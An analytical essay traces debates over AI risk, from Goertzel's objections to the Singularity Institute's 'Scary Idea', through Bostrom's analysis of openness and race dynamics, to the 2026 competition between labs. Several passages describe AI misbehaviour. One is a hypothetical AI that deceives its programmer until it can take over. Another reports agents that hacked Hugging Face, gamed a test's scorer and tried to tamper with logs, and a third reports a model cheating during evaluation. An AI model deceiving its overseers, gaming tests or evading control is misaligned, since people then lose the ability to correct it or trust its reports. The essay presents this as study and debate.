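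Someone then raised comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a producer who is better at everything gains by trading with a less efficient one. Vladimir Nesov replied that the principle compares trading with ignoring the other party, whereas a powerful AI could convert humans into something more useful to it. Suppose the AI gains 10 units a year by trading with humans, nothing by ignoring them, and 100 by building machines out of their matter. Trading is better than ignoring them, as the principle says, but the AI would still gain more by building the machines.

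Goertzel made a better objection in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director. He described a guest lecture that Anna Salamon gave in 2010 to a class he was co-teaching at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI not built on an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, and she used the argument about random minds to support this. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care. By his account, Salamon then argued only that the risk was not zero.

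Goertzel's objection defeats the premise as he stated it. Almost no random string of letters is a good novel, but that doesn't affect a novelist's chances of writing one. The designers' chances depend on how accurately they can achieve the design they intend, which depends on how fragile human value is.

Goertzel's answer here was weaker. He argued that human values must be fairly robust because they have changed throughout history, exist in several forms and will keep evolving alongside technology. A LessWrong reader replied that he had misstated the premise. The main worry was that a roughly human-like value system is hard to implement in the first place, and that most AGI programmers underestimate its complexity and settle for "hacky" solutions. Whether the values later drift is a separate question. The reader was right that Goertzel had missed the main worry. Human values have survived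 a great deal of change in people who already had them, which is little evidence that a programmer can put them into a machine.

Goertzel also described human value in the post as nebulous, fuzzy and always shifting, something people mostly know through experience and empathy and can't put into words. He meant this as an argument against provable safety, but it supports at least as strongly the view that programmers will get values wrong.

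He hoped to teach the values through everyday contact instead of writing them down. Another reader objected that what one can teach a mind depends on the kind of mind it is. Tigers sometimes bite off the arms of handlers who have cared for them for years. For centuries, parents taught their children to avoid sex before marriage, with mixed results, even though children's brains are built for social approval.

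### Takeoff and superintelligent goals

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but had no confident estimate of the odds. He thought it was very unlikely to happen before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual.

Goertzel named the economist Robin Hanson as another knowledgeable person who rejected the Scary Idea. Hanson had given a historical reason for doubt in his debate with Yudkowsky. *Fund UberTool?* imagined a company that develops a set of tools for improving one another and keeps the main improvements to itself. Hanson wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. This is a good reason to distrust any particular company's business plan, but it is less reassuring about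 AGI, because humans still had to do the inventing in all the earlier cases.

By 2012 takeoff was no longer the main point of disagreement. Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* argues that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it comes, a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. It also argues that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could do enormous good. Goertzel agreed with nearly all of this and had recently written his own article on why an intelligence explosion was probable. But he complained that the paper avoided the Scary Idea altogether, since saying that an explosion "could destroy" what people value was so hedged as to be almost obvious.

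In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser then turned to what a superintelligence would want. He relied on Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will*, which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals, because these help with a wide range of final goals.

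Goertzel asked who cared about possibility "in principle". He proposed instead an interdependency thesis, which held that in practice an agent's intelligence is strongly correlated with its goals. He thought a superintelligence would be very unlikely to keep a goal as stupid as rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, or calculating the digits of pi. He also thought that instrumental convergence assumed agents shaped by something like natural selection, while engineers might design theirs carefully.

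Muehlhauser's reply to this last point was new and good. He argued that planning is enough, even without evolution. A system that works out how to achieve its goals will look for ways around any rule that obstructs them, whoever wrote the rule. It also has a reason to keep its final goal, even one that people consider stupid, because it would achieve less of that goal if it adopted a wiser one.

Goertzel doubted that "optimizing" usefully described what a superhuman mind does, and compared the description to a dog's view of a human as an "eating and mating power". He may be right, but someone who cannot say what a superintelligence will do has no grounds for expecting it to be kind. Intelligence may well be correlated with certain goals, as his interdependency thesis holds, but it doesn't follow that those goals are good for humans. A reader also pointed out that some people happily spend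 their lives on pi.

The Institute's side had the stronger arguments in this exchange, but it still hadn't shown how likely the danger was. An AGI that protects its goals is dangerous only if its designers gave it bad ones, so the argument again depends on how accurately designers can give an AGI the goals they intend.

### Proof or experiment

Goertzel's most persuasive objections were to the idea of provably safe AGI. A proof about a physical machine depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists revise. It would also require stating "safe" or "Friendly" as a mathematically precise goal, and nobody knew how to do that. He very much doubted that anyone could prove in advance, even in pure computation theory, that a practical AGI would stay close to its original goal. His own GOLEM design might permit such a proof, but only with an infeasible amount of computing power. He strongly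 suspected that any general intelligence on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

The replies did little to rebut this. One LessWrong reader who favoured more caution agreed that a complete proof was probably out of reach, but said there was a wide range of options between waiting for a proof and building an AI in the hope that it works out. The reader thought AI researchers were at the wrong end of that range, publishing everything and taking no precautions. If code were published or leaked, the hastiest group would set the pace every time an AI designed a successor and someone had to decide how long to check it.

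Goertzel proposed building early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and developing theory from studies of their ethics and cognition. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies in check.

Yudkowsky had attacked this plan years earlier, in a mailing-list exchange with Goertzel. Goertzel had said that experiments might eventually show that a systematic theory of AGI morality was necessary. Yudkowsky answered that without such a theory, one couldn't know whether one needed it. He gave the example of a programmer who believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that AIs improve slowly, and who therefore builds a purely selfish AI. While the AI is weak, it cooperates with its programmer because it benefits from doing so, and the programmer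 sees exactly the results the theory predicted. Later the AI becomes clever enough to see that it would gain more by turning the solar system into computers. It also sees what its programmer expects to hear, so it reports reassuring thoughts for as long as it needs to.

This is the most serious objection made to Goertzel's alternative, and the 2010 post doesn't address it. The objection is weaker if AI improves as gradually as Goertzel expected, because an AI will presumably lie badly before it can lie well, and somebody may catch it.

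### The missing written argument

In that earlier exchange, Goertzel also complained that nothing Yudkowsky had published gave even a rough probability of disaster. Yudkowsky agreed and said his conclusion came from "my vast body of unpublished theory", including a concept he had explained to only two other people. He asked Goertzel to judge the hidden part of his reasoning by the parts he could show, such as a flaw he claimed to have found in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent.

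By 2012 Goertzel had little patience left. He told Muehlhauser that people associated with the Institute still hinted at great unpublished discoveries about Friendly AI, a claim he "somewhat" doubted. When he asked for the argument for the Scary Idea, they sent him to Yudkowsky's blog posts. Michael Anissimov, a longtime staff member, had promised him a rigorous version but never delivered it. Goertzel wanted the Institute to repudiate the idea, argue for it properly, or admit that it was an intuition.

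Muehlhauser replied on 11 March 2012 that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He planned to try to formalise the argument and then write up whatever he still believed.

Some readers thought the complaint was odd. One summarized the whole argument in a few lines under the dialogue: a hard takeoff makes the AI immensely powerful, its goals become fixed as it comes to understand itself, anything short of the full set of human values then leads to horror, and the AI won't find those values unaided. This summary is clear, but it consists mostly of claims Goertzel disputed and offers no evidence for them.

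Others argued that even a 1% risk of extinction justifies drastic caution, because 1% chances come up quite often. Goertzel noted that many people die every day whom advanced AGI might save, and he suspected that humanity would not survive its other technologies without AGI's help. If he was right, there is a risk of extinction either way, so the severity of extinction alone is not a reason to avoid building AGI. But he was arguing against never building AGI, and a ten-year delay would forgo only ten years of protection. That might be worth it if the time made AGI much safer.

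Goertzel ended the dialogue by admitting that his own confidence went beyond his arguments too. He strongly felt that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if raised properly, but he could defend only the claim that it might. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's requires either an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. This is a fair description of democratic politics, but it favors the builder, even though a failed AGI would harm people who had never agreed to the experiment.

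The Singularity Institute could withhold its own papers on a hunch, but it needed an argument to persuade Goertzel to withhold his, and its director said that argument was missing.

### Goertzel's answer to the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares finally made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Goertzel responded in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* and said his conclusion was largely the same as in 2010. He recalled Yudkowsky visiting Webmind in 2000 to persuade the staff that they should perhaps stop building AGI, while also showing them Flare, his own language for building one. That story is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's plan that year to recruit volunteers for a seed AI. Goertzel also misdated his time as the Institute's head of research to the early 2000s, so his memory for dates may be unreliable.

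His main objection was still that the Institute had gone from "might kill everyone" to "almost certainly will" by relying on an argument about random minds. Real AGIs, he wrote, will be "mind children" that start out with some version of human values. He now also cited large language models. Developers can meaningfully influence their behavior through training, which he took as a hint that machines can learn values. He also thought the models showed that intelligence and values are intertwined, much as mammals are both smarter and more compassionate than reptiles.

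If developers can train a model towards one set of values, they can presumably train an equally capable model towards another, which is roughly what the orthogonality thesis predicts. The success of training is good news for careful developers, but it doesn't prevent others from training models with harmful values.

A commenter noted that Goertzel had again overstated the claim he was criticizing. The book's claim is about superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques, but Goertzel said it treated beneficial AGI as impossible. The narrower claim should have interested him, since he thinks language models lack the right architecture for human-level AGI, which is one reason he is building Hyperon differently.

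Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) shared Goertzel's old complaint, writing in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there was still no standard argument to respond to. They granted that the book came closer than anything else to a canonical case, but they found it short of evidence. The written argument Goertzel had asked for now existed, and the dispute was now about whether anything supported it.

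Goertzel again concluded that AGI should be developed openly. He feared that alarm about AGI would drive its development underground, to the least scrupulous people, or lead to regulation that handed control to a small elite. He thought thousands or millions of contributors were less likely to build their own narrow aims into an AGI than a single company or army.

Later events partly support both sides. Researchers can study the safety of working systems, as Goertzel said they could. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught the model cheating many times and helped to establish that it was probably not underperforming on purpose. But AI systems have also misbehaved badly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an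 unsanctioned message board to coordinate a days-long hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, put the number of agents on the board at about 1,200, all in supposedly separate sandboxes. Within four hours they had a universal cheat for the security test they were taking, and they then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, even attempting to tamper with logs. This was not a hard takeoff, and the agents were clumsy enough to get caught, as Goertzel's plan requires. But they were also numerous, deceptive and outside their developers' control, even though nobody had set out to build a random mind. Outsiders needed six days on site at OpenAI to reconstruct what happened, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

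## What did Bostrom conclude about openness in AI development?

OpenCog was always short of money and programmers, so arguments about opening an AGI project had few practical consequences. That changed in December 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI, a well-funded lab. Musk said the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Within days the blogger Scott Alexander objected, in an essay called *Should AI Be Open?*, that publishing everything would help careless developers as well as careful ones. The essay reached OpenAI's founders, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, conceded much of its argument in a private message in January 2016. He wrote that open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should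 share everything for the time being, because this helped with recruitment, but share less as it got closer to AGI.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the question that spring in a report, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). The journal *Global Policy* published his article of the same name in May 2017. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists the report among the results of a grant programme that Musk helped to fund, so Musk probably helped pay for a sceptical examination of his argument.

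Bostrom writes that he knows of no academic work directly on openness in AI. He cites neither Hibbard's conference paper nor Goertzel and Pitt's article, though both had dealt with it. Yudkowsky appears in his references only as a co-author of a paper on cooperation between programs. Bostrom thanks Muehlhauser and Legg for comments, so he knew people from the earlier debate, but nothing in the article suggests that he was answering Goertzel. He seems to have worked out the arguments on both sides himself.

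### Several kinds of openness

Bostrom used "openness" by default to mean releasing all relevant source code promptly and publishing algorithms and insights freely. A lab can also be open, to varying degrees, about its data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals. He noted that even the most open labs of 2016 could have gone further by putting always-on webcams in their offices and letting strangers join in. Distinguishing these kinds of openness also clarifies the earlier debate, because in 2001 the Singularity Institute was open about its goals and its theory of Friendliness but planned to keep its program closed.

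Bostrom favoured nearly every kind of openness for the short term. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so sharing it spreads the benefits sooner. He was less sure about the medium term, in which companies decide how much new research to pay for. A rule that forced them all to share might reduce their profits from new ideas and therefore their research spending, but it would also reduce duplicated work and patent disputes. A single lab that chose to become more open would probably speed progress. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm over this period, for instance by preventing many of the 1.2 million annual road deaths.

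For the long term, Bostrom considered how openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people AI empowers to use it for the common good. Openness might affect both by speeding up AI development, narrowing the gaps between competing developers, and getting more outsiders involved.

The Institute had worried mainly about speed. Bostrom agreed that faster development leaves less time to solve the control problem. He added that safety work might not keep up, because safety researchers would probably share most of their results anyway, so extra openness would mainly help other researchers. In the earlier notation, *C*, the time until a careless project succeeds, would fall by more than *F*, the time needed to solve Friendliness. But he gave this little weight, because he expected a bit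 more openness to change the pace only modestly and thought an earlier superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war.

### A race too close to pause

Bostrom worried much more about how far the leading lab would be ahead of the others. If all labs have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and several will approach superintelligence at about the same time. In his example, developers need six months after building an AI to make it controllable, and they cannot start earlier because the work depends on the details of the finished system. A lab with a year's lead has time for this work, but one with a three-month lead must either skip it or let a less careful rival pass.

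This danger differs from the one in the Institute's argument because it doesn't depend on how soon AGI arrives. Twenty closely matched labs in 2100 could be in a worse position than a single lab in 2040 with two years to spare.

A close race also makes it hard to accept a safe AI that performs worse. Bostrom imagined one that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe AI. A lab far ahead could tolerate this for a while as it looked for a better method or negotiated a ban on the unsafe version, but a lab barely ahead would lose its lead.

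The number of labs also matters because, as with groups that have a copy of an AGI's code, only one has to go ahead without safeguards. If each lab independently had a 10% chance of doing so (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would is 27% with three labs and 88% with twenty.

On the political problem, Bostrom accepted Musk's main point that a closer race makes it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of AI. But he thought openness might still help a small group win, depending on what was holding AI back. Openness would favour governments and rich companies if the bottleneck was computing power, since they could afford more computers, but it would favour small teams if all that was missing was one last idea.

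He illustrated this with a simple model in which building an AI takes *k* key ideas. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any particular idea in the time available. Ten researchers working together have a 65% chance. If they need three ideas and nobody publishes, the group is about 276 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If other people have published two of them, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to find the third. Publication therefore helps small teams compete, including both open-source teams and teams that nobody would want to trust with the future.

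Bostrom also worried about a world with many independent powers. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, such as an engineered microbe that anyone can make and nobody can stop, someone will eventually use it. He thought a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could prevent this, and that openness made a singleton less likely. He returned to the danger of such technologies in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). People who share Goertzel and Pitt's distrust of elites, though, may want to avoid a singleton. Bostrom's definition covers both a dictatorship and a world government that answers to everybody, and he did not estimate which one a closed race would be more likely to produce.

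Goertzel and Pitt hoped that a community of AGIs with roughly equal power would keep any one of them in check. Bostrom doubted this would protect humans, noting that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species. AIs built from the same public code might also share a flaw, in which case they would all fail together.

### What the race model adds

Bostrom's argument assumes that labs take fewer precautions when their rivals are close. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already derived this from a simple game in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success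 at 1 − *e*. Here *e* measures enmity, from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Each team wins one time in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if this exceeds 1.

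Extra rivals therefore make a team more reckless by making it less likely to win. If all teams are equally likely to win, a team with one rival has a 50% chance of facing the consequences of its own shortcuts. With nineteen rivals, that chance falls to 5%, so the team has less reason to avoid shortcuts.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that knows it is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

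| | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities unknown, *e* = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Capabilities public, *e* = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Capabilities unknown, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Capabilities public, *e* = 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In this case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

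Openness could plausibly raise the risk in this game by adding teams, revealing capabilities, and narrowing the differences in capability (a lower *μ*). But it could also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries for that purpose. In the table, halving the enmity between two teams that know nothing about capabilities eliminates the risk, although five fairly friendly teams are still more dangerous than two hostile ones.

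The game leaves out the main benefit that Goertzel and Pitt claimed for openness, which is that outsiders can catch honest mistakes. Every team in the game knows exactly how safe its own AI is, so disasters come only from risks that somebody took on purpose. The model has no counterpart to Yudkowsky's early proposals, which he trusted for years and later thought would have been fatal. It gives a good reason to fear close races, but it can't settle whether openness does more harm than good.

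### What outsiders could contribute

Bostrom did consider honest mistakes. He pointed out that secrecy keeps outside experts from making an AI either safer or more capable, so at first sight the two effects cancel out. But he gave two reasons why outside help might improve safety more than capability. Developers get more objective feedback about whether a system works than about whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety. Outsiders also have less to gain from a particular lab's success, so they may put more of their effort into safety, which benefits everyone.

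This improves on Goertzel and Pitt's appeal to Linus's law, because it explains why openness might lower *F* by more than *C*. But Bostrom offered it as speculation, and he made an exception for unusually altruistic groups, which might lose their focus on safety if they let less conscientious people in. He added in a note that most groups will consider themselves unusually altruistic whether or not they are, a warning the Singularity Institute should have taken seriously.

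### His verdict on each kind

Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about a project's values, goals and governance. If competitors can see that they would benefit from a rival's success, they have less reason to rush. He suggested that labs might strengthen this effect by owning shares in one another.

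Bostrom thought the effects of openness about capabilities were more mixed. It helps governments and the public prepare, but it may also intensify the race, as in the model.

Bostrom thought the effects of openness about source code and science depended on timing. Anything a lab publishes decades before superintelligence will probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing it early does little harm. Publishing close to superintelligence removes the leading project's ability to slow down. A project could therefore start open and close later, as Sutskever had proposed to OpenAI's founders.

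Bostrom objected that under this plan, a lab that can close whenever it likes has made no credible promise to share advanced AI. Preventing a monopoly was one of the main reasons to want openness, so Sutskever's plan undercut Musk's argument for founding the lab. Bostrom had also thought that early openness might create a norm that labs would later find hard to abandon. OpenAI later kept the weights of its best models private, which is evidence against this.

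Bostrom's overall judgement depended on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths, so for someone who cares only about people alive now, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by roughly one percentage point. A far smaller reduction would justify the wait for someone who gives future generations equal weight. A close race also looks better to someone who cares only about people alive now, because a small share of an enormous future is much better than none, and a larger share adds comparatively little.

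Two people could therefore agree about every effect of openness and still disagree about whether to publish. Bostrom thought that, from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, a closer race was bad for the control problem and probably bad for the political problem too. He called his conclusions tentative but favoured partial openness, in which outsiders can work on a project's safety and supervise its plans without getting all of its code.

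### The race in 2026

The leading labs now keep their best models closed, but the race is still close. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on one widely used index on 1 September were closed and the next four were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

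Other measurements of the gap vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Raschka noted that labs may also have stronger models they haven't released. Open weights are also only one of Bostrom's dimensions of openness. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

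Closed labs also have only short leads over one another. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. A lab that needed Bostrom's six months of control work would probably lose its lead, even if it had never published any code.

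So keeping their code closed has not given the leading labs much room to slow down. This weakens the case for nondisclosure by any single lab, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, because full publication might shrink the gaps between labs from months to weeks and bring in many more competitors. Earlier openness probably also helped make the race close, since nearly all of these labs build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

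In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage.

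The delay is only weak evidence against Bostrom's claim that a leader in a close race cannot pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the delay is a poor test of whether rivals would overtake a lab that really stopped. Better security might still be worth having, whatever the effect on timing.

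Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its capabilities research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

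Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, though he also wants companies to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, the same pressure Bostrom described. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. Sutskever was among those who added a supporting comment.

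Amodei also wants the law to require outside evaluators inside every leading lab, with roughly the access of an employee. This is close to the partial openness Bostrom recommended, and it might catch some of the mistakes that worried Goertzel without giving rivals the code. Anthropic has already let evaluators in voluntarily. But Bostrom's objection to reversible openness applies here too, because until a law requires the access, a lab can withdraw it when it matters most.
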